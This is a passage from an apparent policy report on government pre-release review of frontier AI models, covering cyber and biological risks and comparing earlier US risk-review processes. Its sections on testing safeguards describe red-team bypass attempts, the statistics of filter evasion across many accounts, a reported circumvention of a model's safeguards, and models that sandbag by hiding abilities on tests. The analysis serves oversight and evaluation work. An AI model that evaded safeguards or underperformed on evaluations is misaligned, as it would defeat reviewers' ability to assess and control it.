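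Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are valid covers only the 6,376 candidates that outside security firms reviewed, so the curl result need not contradict it. Another 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers without that review. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic described human validation as its bottleneck in October, when it launched a scanner whose results maintainers sort through themselves. The scanner speeds up reporting by giving more work to maintainers, who are already short of time.

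The low exploitation count is harder to interpret, because the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have repaired the useful ones first. Many of the flaws have no public record yet, because Anthropic withholds details until users have had time to update. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that the company was asking the public to trust it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Government reviewers could check the unpublished findings without exposing anyone to attack, and should do so before they cite Glasswing as a reason to stage another model's release.

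For now, the results support staged release for organisations that can repair their own software. Anthropic reports that business customers used a less capable model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they were fixing their own code. The evidence is much weaker for software maintained by volunteers.

These figures also give a rough idea of how long staging should last. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, though that average probably leaves out the hardest cases, since maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them by May. Industry convention then gives users about 45 days to install a patch before the details are published. The total is about 59 days, whereas GPT-5.6's preview lasted 13. UK AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so a stage much longer than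 that would protect little. Officials should pick an end date between these two limits and judge progress by the worst flaws in the most widely used software, because the full backlog will not clear in time.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, could relieve part of this pressure. The administration launched it on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline that the Congressional Research Service calculates from the order. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it with companies that volunteer. It is meant to stop organisations scanning the same software twice, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to patch first. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise reports.

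In August, CISA and the Treasury added software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), qualifying reports open a case in VINCE, CISA's existing platform for coordinating the disclosure of flaws. Removing duplicates is useful because there can be many of them. VulnCheck counted 2 in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November.

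Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't require companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At Gold Eagle's launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. A central store of unpatched flaws would be a valuable target for any intelligence service. Companies also had reason to hesitate to share information, because the main legal protections for sharing it were then authorised only until 30 September, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

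Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems about right, since sorting reports saves maintainers' time but somebody still has to write, test and install each fix. The government could do more for release decisions by paying for that work and tracking how long it takes.

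### Who gets to be a trusted partner

Early access is valuable, and critics suspect that large firms will get most of it. De Mooy objects that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups lack the standing to negotiate a place on a list with unpublished criteria. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed its AI review framework with selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published.

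The best reply is that many large firms belong on the list because other organisations rely on their software, so one repair protects many users. Anthropic chose its first partners for this reason. A short list also limits misuse. If each partner had a 1% chance of letting an attacker in during the preview, the chance of at least one breach would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200.

That reply works well for companies that write widely used software, but it doesn't justify giving a model to a large bank before a small one, or keeping the criteria secret. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to Glasswing in June, including open-source providers. But Jessica Ji of CSET told IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that there was still "a huge, open question" about the benefit to those with fewer resources. She also questioned whether AI companies should set the terms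 of such partnerships.

The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for early access to models, based on an organisation's function. An applicant might qualify by showing what it maintains or defends, how it will secure its access, and how quickly it can fix the problems it finds. Small hospitals and utilities could share access through a security provider that serves many of them. The terms should also limit early access to defensive work, so that a partner can't use a better model to get ahead of its competitors.

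### Layers of defence in biology

Biological mitigation has to interrupt an attack at several points, because an early-access programme cannot protect people from a pathogen the way it can help defenders patch software. In August, RAND (2026) published a strategy with nine measures, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Measures | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models; managed access programmes and platforms for sensitive systems |
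| Access to materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers |
| Deterrence | 3 | Early warning, attribution of attacks, rapid response to outbreaks |
| Detection of misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use; sharing of warning signs between companies and governments |

The measures needed depend on the attacker. RAND expects that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with little expertise. A well-funded group or a state can work around those barriers, so for them the strategy aims to make an attack require more resources and the attacker easier to catch.

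Layers of safeguards multiply each other's effect only if they fail independently. If three independent layers each stop 80% of attempts, 0.2³ = 0.8% get past all three. If any false identity that gets past one layer also gets past a second, those two act as a single layer and 4% get through. AI could cause layers to fail together in this way. In a RAND podcast (2026), the report's lead author, Steph Guerra, lists help with evading biosecurity controls as one of three main risks, alongside easier access to weapons and the design of novel ones.

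Release conditions can cover at most five of the nine measures, those on AI access and monitoring. Governments and other industries have to supply the rest. RAND warns that some will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Officials should record which measures they are relying on and whether those are already working.

Managed access is the biological counterpart of cyber account checks. Researchers get more help from a model than the public does, in return for checks on their identity and how they use it. OpenAI applied this approach in April 2026 to GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model it restricted over biosecurity concerns. The records could also help DNA suppliers. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends checking audit logs before DNA synthesis, which could let a supplier see how a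 customer arrived at an unusual sequence.

### DNA synthesis screening

When DNA suppliers that screen orders find a sequence linked to a pathogen or toxin, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. In the United States this screening has mostly been voluntary. Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA provider, argues that careful companies lose orders to those that skip the checks (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

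The rules became stricter on 5 November 2026, when the government issued a national screening policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which draws on reporting by *Science*, explains that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, which have to verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending around 11 October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

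The policy still has large gaps. It doesn't bind private buyers, it covers only newly made machines, and it encourages manufacturers to take back old ones but doesn't require them to. It applies to sequences of 50 bases or more, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that someone could evade it by dividing an order between suppliers. NIST has to oversee the system without enough guaranteed funding.

Screening also has to recognise dangerous sequences that resemble nothing on a list. AI can redesign a sequence while keeping its function, which defeats a check based on resemblance alone. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a federal standard was due to base screening on function instead of resemblance from 13 October, but the promised guidance had not appeared by 2 October.

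Congress could extend the duty to screen to every provider. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Secretary to require screening of all orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress should use existing text to close the gap. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread abroad if foreign suppliers had to meet them to sell in the US.

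Until such a law passes, officials shouldn't relax a model's biological safeguards because they assume a DNA supplier will stop an attacker. Even full screening would leave other routes open. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch.

### Detection and countermeasures

Britain is spending public money on the last layers of defence against biological threats. Its AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026, will first work on detecting these threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The lab will be an independent non-profit that works with the government's health, animal-health and defence laboratories, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare to assess drugs that AI has designed.

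Unlike the government's £100 million, the contributions from OpenAI and Anthropic are computing and model credits, access to models and technical support, so they might not cover laboratory equipment or salaries. The lab will also depend on the two developers for some of its main tools. This dependence is acceptable for work on vaccines, but it would create a conflict of interest if the lab's advice determined whether those developers could release a model.

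Faster detection and vaccines will not change a release decision within 30 days, but over several years they could reduce the damage from an attack and let officials accept a somewhat more capable model. Officials should raise a threshold only after the new defences have worked in exercises.

### How testers check safeguards

Conditional release depends on working safeguards, so testers first specify what a safeguard has to stop. They then run a fixed set of prohibited and legitimate requests, because a filter that blocks everything would pass a test of only prohibited requests. Next, skilled attackers spend a set number of hours trying to get past the safeguard, while testers check whether the developer's monitoring detects the successful attempts and how quickly staff respond. After any fix, testers repeat the whole set of tests, since the fix can create new weaknesses.

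A filter that blocks every attack in a test may still let some through after release. If 300 test attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. At a 1% success rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer suspends an account after five flagged attempts, the chance falls to about 5% per account. An attacker who can open 20 accounts again has a 63% chance, so the filter's value depends partly on how well identity checks prevent people from opening multiple accounts.

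False alarms limit how effective monitoring can be. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 50 malicious ones a day. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will produce about 10,050 alerts, of which about 50 are real. Staff can't read them all closely, so testers should measure both how many real attacks the filter flags and how many are still identified after the alerts are sorted.

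Safeguards also face new attacks after they pass testing. On 22 May 2026 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like Mythos Preview. It released Fable 5 with new safeguards less than three weeks later, and Amazon's researchers found a way around them within two days. People share bypass techniques, and a later model update can undo a protection that used to work. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) concludes from earlier safety research that no single layer of protection is enough and that developers have to keep monitoring. Developers can also pay outsiders who report a bypass, so that skilled people keep testing the safeguards after the official testers have finished.

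### One model on two tracks

Suppose a developer submits Model C, which will run only on the developer's servers. Officials run the biological and cyber reviews at the same time and get different results.

| Step | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Solves 56 of 100 laboratory tasks; the model in the last human trial solved 50 | Takes over a defended test network in 26 of 40 runs; the threshold is 20 |
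| Interpretation | The difference could be chance, so the trial's estimate still applies provisionally | Above the threshold |
| Safeguards | Not needed for the decision | A filter withstood 300 attacks but blocks much defensive work |
| Value of a head start | Little, since there is nothing to patch | High, since partners maintain widely used software |
| Outcome | Release | Staged release |

In this example, officials had already judged the older model's estimated uplift acceptable. They clear Model C for biology and give it priority in the next laboratory trial.

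The developer can follow both decisions by offering two versions. On day 30, everyone gets a version that answers biological questions normally but blocks advanced cyber requests. For 60 days, trusted partners get a version without the cyber block and use it to repair their software. On day 90, the developer may open the cyber functions more widely to verified professionals, unless officials use their one extension.

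This works only because the filter separates the two abilities. If testers had repeatedly got past it, the public version would have given attackers the same help as the partners' version. Officials would then have had to stage the release of the whole model, and biologists would have waited 60 days for a tool that the biological review had cleared. The stricter cyber result would also apply to the whole model if the developer wanted to publish the weights.

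### Reopening a decision

Officials should state in advance what would make them look at a released model again:

- a new way around the safeguards that scores above a set level of severity
- a repeat capability screen that rises by more than a stated amount
- an incident that investigators trace to the model
- a change in outside defences, such as a lapse in DNA screening or the repair of a critical group of flaws
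- general sale of an equally capable model without similar safeguards

The last two can justify loosening a restriction as well as tightening one. If an open model with the same cyber ability appears on day 50 of Model C's preview, the partners will have lost most of their advantage, and officials should consider ending the preview early so that other defenders can catch up.

Some events leave no time for a full review. For these, the rule could let officials impose an emergency restriction under an existing law if they gave reasons the same day. The restriction would lapse after 72 hours unless they completed a proper decision. Under such a rule, Commerce's order of 12 June would have expired on 15 June if the department had still not explained it.

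An emergency measure should also be as narrow as the danger allows. Universities, health systems and banks build services on these models. According to De Mooy, they learned from the June shutdown that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier without warning. If the problem is in one cyber function, the developer can disable that function and leave the rest of the model running.

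## How earlier government risk reviews performed

The US government already uses standing procedures to make several kinds of security judgement. Four of these procedures resemble an AI review in some way, and all four have run long enough for outsiders to find faults. Foreign investment review has the strongest legal basis, with deadlines and a decision-maker set by statute.

| Process | Trigger | Who decides | Record | What reviewers found |
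|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism Risk Assessment | A date, every two years | Nobody directly; it informs spending | A largely secret report that ranks threats | It treated terrorists' choices as fixed odds |
| Pathogen research review (2017 framework) | A grant proposal likely to produce a more dangerous pathogen | The funding agency, after a departmental review | Few public details | A vague trigger and very few cases |
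| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | An agency learns of an unknown software flaw | A board of agencies | A classified yearly report with a short public appendix | Exemptions and missing totals |
| Foreign investment review (CFIUS) | A foreign investment in a US business | A committee of agencies, or the President | A yearly report to Congress, with a public version | A growing workload and deadlines that can restart |

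### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

In April 2004 a presidential directive, HSPD-10, required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefence spending. DHS finished the first assessment in January 2006. It ranked 28 biological agents by risk using an event tree, a method engineers developed for nuclear reactor accidents.

An event tree divides an attack into stages and gives every possible outcome at each stage a probability, which can depend on what happened earlier. A complete path through the tree is a scenario. Its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path:

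P(scenario) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An agent's risk is then the sum, over all its scenarios, of each scenario's probability times the deaths it would cause. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk*, the tree had 17 stages, running from the terrorists' first decision to the detection of the attack. The largest tree for a single agent contained 192,928 scenarios. Experts supplied the probabilities, and the software drew 500 random sets of them to show how uncertain the results were.

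DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the method. Its unanimous 2008 report called for an improved assessment and advised DHS to correct the existing one's faults before basing decisions on it. The most serious fault was that experts assigned odds to terrorists' decisions as if they were estimating the chance of an earthquake. Unlike earthquakes, terrorists can respond to defenses. For example, a terrorist who sees the government stockpile a vaccine against one agent can choose another.

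In a simplified example, an attack with agent A would kill 1,000 people and one with agent B would kill 800. Experts estimate an 80% chance that an attacker would choose A. The government then buys a vaccine that cuts deaths from A by 90%.

| | Deaths from A | Deaths from B | Expected deaths with fixed odds | Deaths if the attacker picks the worse agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the vaccine | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 1,000 |
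| After the vaccine | 100 | 800 | 240 | 800 |

The vaccine appears to reduce expected deaths by 75% if the odds are fixed, but it reduces them by 20% if the attacker adapts. The council therefore wanted the analysis to calculate the attacker's choice, and described three kinds of model that would do this.

Parnell, Borio and three colleagues, who all served on the council's committee, also argue in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that multiplying many small probabilities would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant in advance. This is less convincing, because any one scenario should have a small probability, and the probabilities in a tree that covers enough scenarios can still add up to a large total. The real mistake is holding the probabilities constant while the defences change.

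Models of an adaptive attacker depend on someone's guess about what the attacker wants and knows, and a wrong guess could mislead officials as badly as wrong odds in an event tree. The council allowed for this by recommending such models in addition to event trees.

It also objected that DHS published each agent's risk as a share of the total for all agents and did not report the total. If every risk had doubled, the published shares would have stayed the same. Officials could see which agent ranked highest but not whether any of them justified more spending. The model of how disease spreads was also more detailed than the data could support for any pathogen on the list, which Parnell and colleagues say gave an illusion of precision.

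The committee sent DHS interim advice in November 2006 but had learned of no progress when it finished deliberating in May 2007. The 2008 edition of the assessment contained refinements, but they did not change the views of Parnell and colleagues. DHS promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions, which left the department to decide which ones qualified. The assessments continued, and in January 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that DHS still needed more specific guidance on how its own offices should use them.

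### Research that could make pathogens more dangerous

Some scientists alter pathogens to learn which changes would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments of this kind on influenza and two coronaviruses. It ended the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review framework.

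The framework applied to proposals that HHS was considering for funding. The funding agency referred a proposal to a committee of HHS officials if it had passed scientific review and the agency could reasonably anticipate that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The committee's criteria included scientific merit, risks and benefits, and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The committee then advised the agency, which made the funding decision.

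By most public counts, this committee reviewed only three projects in the framework's first five years. That could mean that very little research of this kind existed, or that agencies were failing to refer it. Outsiders could not tell which, because HHS published little about the proposals it considered or the reasons for its decisions. GAO reported in January 2023 that the framework did not define "reasonably anticipated", so two officials could disagree about whether to refer the same proposal. Two months later, a federal advisory board recommended that the government also cover experiments that start with a less dangerous pathogen but could produce one capable of causing a pandemic.

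The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it was due, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and restricted it elsewhere. Two days after the order, the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American life-science research, stopped considering new awards for work that met the order's definition, according to Reason (2025). The science office did not approve a permanent policy until 20 July 2026, so researchers spent 441 days knowing that the rules would change but not what the permanent ones would be.

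The new policy bans federal funding for two categories of research. The first is dangerous gain-of-function research, which the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* summarises as work that enhances a biological agent's properties in ways that make it more dangerous. The second is research in foreign countries of concern or by entities linked to them. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on the potential consequences of the research. Dropping the list should help with unfamiliar organisms, but there is more room to disagree about consequences than about whether a pathogen is on a list.

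Researchers, institutions and funding agencies must each attest that a project falls outside the banned categories before it can start, according to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the HHS office for preparedness and response. Requiring several people to sign is an improvement on an optional referral, but the researcher and the institution both want the grant, so their attestations alone are weak evidence.

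Under the policy, an independent body would also review potentially dangerous research and publish information about its work. This would address the old criticism that the department paying for research also judged whether it was safe. *Reason* noted in 2025 that biosafety advocates wanted oversight outside that department and that establishing it would take an act of Congress. A body created by policy alone may be easier for a later administration to weaken, as what happened to the 2024 policy suggests.

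The policy addresses AI only through monitoring. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the science office will convene an interagency group to follow developments involving both AI and biology. The policy does not make the use of AI a reason to ban funding for biological research.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

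When a US agency discovers a flaw that a software maker does not know about, called a zero-day, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret and use it to hack foreign targets. Since 2010 the government has had a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps:

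1. The agency submits the flaw to a secretariat with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. They have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work.
4. If they can't agree, a board of agency representatives votes.
5. After a vote to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so.

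The board reviews each decision to withhold a flaw every year. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, the board has one business day to reconsider. An AI review could copy this combination of a scheduled review and a trigger for an earlier one more directly than any other part of the VEP.

The government released a redacted version of the procedure's original charter in 2016, and only after a lawsuit. A revised charter in November 2017 put the National Security Council in charge and made the criteria public. They cover defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commercial effects, and relations with other countries. The charter favours disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it, but does not weight the criteria. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, told Zero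 Day that no reliable formula exists for such judgements. Even a software maker may not know how many medical devices or banking machines contain its code.

The written procedure was also a poor guide to what agencies did. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed its flaws, and that it did so internally instead of bringing them to the other agencies. Exemptions remain a problem, because flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement, or receives from a foreign government under a memorandum, do not have to go through review. The chair learns of these exclusions, and the agencies report them to one another, but the public is not told how many there are.

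Officials used to say they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. The first actual count came from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including 10 reconsidered from earlier years. The appendix does not give the number reviewed, so outsiders cannot check the percentage. A 90% disclosure rate would mean the board considered about 43 flaws and withheld about 4.

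Even with that number, a disclosure rate would be incomplete because it doesn't show how long the government kept each flaw before reporting it. A flaw that the government uses for seven years and then reports to the maker counts the same as one it reports within a week. Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study in which one set of flaws generally lasted seven years or more before somebody disclosed or accidentally removed them.

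Congress requires the public appendix to state how many disclosed flaws are known to have been patched (statute on GovInfo). ODNI said the number is unknown because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. This gap has become more serious. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat analysts recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The analysts suggest that most of the growth comes from flaws already public, which attackers may be using AI to exploit faster. Disclosure protects users only once they install a patch, and until then it can also help attackers.

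AI could overwhelm the board too. Monthly disclosures of flaws across the software industry rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Few of those flaws would come before the board, which handles only what the government finds or acquires. But if agencies used AI to find a hundred times as many flaws as they disclosed in 2023, the board would have to review 3,900 a year, or about 15 every working day. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the process needs to change to handle the coming volume.

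### Foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews deals that give a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also covered some smaller investments, such as those in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data. The Treasury chairs the committee, and other members include the departments of Defense, Commerce, Justice and Homeland Security.

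Most companies notify the committee voluntarily, although some deals require a filing. The committee can also call in a deal that nobody reported, even after it has closed. The law then sets a series of deadlines:

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Review | 45 days |
| Investigation, if the review leaves concerns | 45 days |
| Extension in extraordinary circumstances | 15 days |
| Decision by the President, if the committee refers the deal | 15 days |

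A full case without the extension takes up to 105 days. Companies with a simple deal can file a short declaration instead, which the committee must assess within 30 days. The intelligence agencies prepare a separate threat analysis, so the officials who negotiate with the companies don't write it themselves.

The committee rarely needs a presidential ban, because it can clear a deal on conditions. A buyer might agree to keep certain data in the United States, appoint a government-approved security officer, or give up control of one part of the business. The government can fine companies that break these agreements. Negotiation suits deals that differ widely, but the terms usually stay confidential, which makes past deals less useful as precedent.

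The deadlines can also be reset. When time runs short, the parties can withdraw their notice and refile, which restarts the process. They often agree to this because the alternative may be a referral to the President. A legal deadline speeds up decisions only if the office has enough staff to meet it. GAO found in 2018 that the committee's caseload had grown by more than half between 2011 and 2016, and officials worried that they lacked the staff to keep up.

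Courts have limited the committee's secrecy. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, though judges could not review the President's security judgement itself. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic would have been very different under that standard.

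The same law produced different results under two presidents when Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, tried to buy U.S. Steel. The committee failed to agree, and President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the purchase in June 2025, on terms that gave the government a special share with veto rights. The terms had changed, so the two decisions were not strictly about the same deal. Still, the outcome depended heavily on who was in office, despite statutory deadlines and a required threat analysis.

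Congress gets a yearly report on the committee's work, and the public version gives the number of filings, investigations and withdrawals. Outsiders can therefore see how often parties withdraw. The VEP disclosed no comparable detail, only one page with two totals.

### What transfers to AI models

None of these schedules is fast enough for AI. UK AISI estimates that the length of cyber task leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold (2^(24/4.7)) during the two years between bioterrorism assessments. A 105-day investment case would take longer than two of the 49-day gaps between a leading developer's frontier releases. An AI review can copy the investment committee's sequence of a short first look and a longer investigation, but it needs shorter time limits.

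An AI review would also have to give clearance a different effect than CFIUS does. When CFIUS clears a deal, the parties get a safe harbour, which means the government generally can't reopen the case unless they gave false information or seriously broke their agreement. Permanent protection would be dangerous for a model that its developer keeps changing, but temporary protection could still be useful. The government could promise not to restrict a cleared model on grounds the review had already considered, until a scheduled retest or a material change to the model. This would give developers a reason to submit their models, which Executive Order 14409 barely does. The promise would probably need a statute to bind Commerce's export-control powers reliably.

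The council's criticism of fixed odds applies to decisions about access to AI models. If officials restrict one model and assume that attackers will keep trying to use it, they will overstate how much harm they have prevented, because some attackers will switch to an open model of similar ability.

AI testers can examine a finished model before its release and measure at least some of what it does, whereas biologists have to predict what an experiment will produce. The dispute over "reasonably anticipated" in pathogen research oversight arose from that uncertainty. AI reviewers lose this advantage if the danger arises during training or internal use, because officials would again have to rely on a prediction.

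The VEP also has a potential conflict of interest, because the NSA runs its secretariat and is one of the agencies that benefit from keeping flaws secret. A similar conflict could arise under the AI order, since the NSA Director sets the threshold for covered models and the agency may also want to use those models to find flaws. The NSA's expertise is hard to replace, but the order requires consultation, which gives a defensive agency less protection than its vote on the VEP board. The VEP also exempts flaws acquired under non-disclosure agreements. If agencies treated flaws found during a model test as covered by the developer's confidentiality terms, they might never review them for disclosure.

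Earlier reviews differ from AI reviews most in who holds the information and why they share it. In the VEP, the government already knows about the software flaw. Scientists describe their experiments because they want a grant, and investors report their deals because the government could later force them to sell. AI developers know far more than officials about their unreleased models, but they don't depend on federal grants, and no law makes a release conditional on review.

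*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes closing this gap with regular government interviews of developers' employees and with auditors stationed inside the companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. This would suit models that change continuously, because auditors could notice a sudden gain in ability months before a company submitted anything for testing. But a nuclear operator has to admit inspectors to keep its licence. Without a comparable law for AI, a developer could ask the auditors to leave as soon as they found something that would delay a release.

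## Evidence that shows whether the process works

Outsiders still can't judge the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, because for years nobody published even basic counts of what it did. An AI review will have the same problem unless officials decide at the start what data to collect about their own performance. The table lists six questions they should be able to answer, with a measure for each.

| Question | Measure | Can cyber reviewers answer it? | Can biological reviewers answer it? | Public answer today |
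|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two teams get the same result? | Agreement between separate reviews of the same models | Yes, within weeks | Yes for written and computer-based tests; slowly for laboratory trials | Apparently none for full reviews |
| Do scores predict real-world harm? | Incidents traced to each model, compared with its earlier scores | Partly | No, because attacks are too rare | Apparently none |
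| Does the process catch dangerous models submitted blind? | Share of planted models that reviewers flag | Yes | Partly | Apparently none |
| Did findings change a release or a safeguard? | Share of recommendations that developers carried out | Yes | Yes | Partial, from developers' own reports |
| Did harm or patching time fall? | Time from report to repair, compared with similar software outside the scheme | Yes for patching; partly for harm | No for harm; exercises can test outside defences | Partial, from patch counts without a comparison group |
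| What delay and cost did it impose? | Days of waiting, spending and disruption | Yes | Yes | Partial, mainly from June 2026 |

The August framework has added almost nothing to the last column. According to CBS News, neither the administration nor the companies have to release review results, or even say whether a company took part.

### Agreement between teams

To test agreement, two teams should receive the same models and protocol, work separately, and record their verdicts before comparing them. Suppose each team reviews 20 models and flags 4 as dangerous, and 3 of the flagged models are the same. The teams agree on 18 of the 20 models, or 90%. However, two teams that each flagged 4 models at random would agree on about 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), because both would clear most of them. A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

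κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The disagreements also matter more than the 90% agreement rate suggests, because for 2 of the 5 models that at least one team flagged, the verdict depended on which team did the review.

CAISI and UK AISI are the obvious pair for such a comparison, but it is becoming harder to arrange. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Testing in sequence could help, since the British team would start without knowing the American result. But the team would need to receive the same version of the model soon afterwards, which doesn't always happen. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary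 committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at its release.

Two teams can easily repeat written tests and agent tasks in biology. Repeating the trial with 153 novices would take another eight weeks in the laboratory and new recruits, so officials could only occasionally check whether two teams agree on uplift.

### Scores and later harm

Cyber officials could record a predicted risk score for each model they review and later compare it with the incidents that investigators trace to that model. The comparison is difficult because the safeguards chosen after the review affect how many incidents occur. Suppose ten high-scoring models get strong safeguards, ten low-scoring models get weak ones, and investigators trace five serious attacks to each group. The scores would appear useless, even though the strong safeguards may have prevented many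 attacks with the first group.

Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison because nobody can restrict them after release. Officials could score each model at release and track whether higher-scoring models are used in more attacks. However, attacks would be hard to attribute to a particular model, because an attacker who runs one on private machines leaves no account records for investigators.

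State laws could supply some of the missing data. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence, with government bodies checking what developers disclose. A federal reviewer could compare the incident reports made under SB 53 with the scores it had already recorded, though the state still has to make sure those reports contain enough information.

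There are too few biological attacks to check the process by comparing its assessments with actual attacks. Comparing quick-test scores with later laboratory trials would test whether the scores predict laboratory success, but not whether laboratory success predicts an attack.

### Blind submissions

Banks and airports test their controls by sending through forged notes or dummy weapons. An AI review could be tested in the same way, using models whose abilities another team has already established. The reviewers would receive these models unnamed among ordinary submissions and would not know how many were planted. The planted models must include harmless ones too, or a team that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

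In cyber, a suitable planted model would be one that has already taken over a defended test network many times. A few planted models should be harder to catch, such as one trained to hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on tests. Researchers call this sandbagging, and a review that relies on a model's ordinary performance will miss it. If reviewers flag 18 of 20 dangerous models, the catch rate is 90%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%.

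The computing would cost about $270,000, less than 3% of CAISI's yearly budget. This assumes 40 runs on each of 20 dangerous and 20 harmless models, at $168 per run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's hardest range. It excludes staff time.

Keeping the test blind is harder, since an experienced tester may recognise a model by its style or typical mistakes. Afterwards, the organisers should ask reviewers to guess which models were planted. If their guesses are much better than chance, the result doesn't show how they handle real submissions. The organisers should come from outside the reviewing agency. An inspector general or the Government Accountability Office could run the test if it hired technical help.

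Biologists have no AI model that is known to enable a biological weapon, and building one to test the process would be reckless. They can still plant models with known scores and check whether reviewers find the differences between them. This shows whether reviewers measure the scores accurately, but not whether the scores reflect the actual risk.

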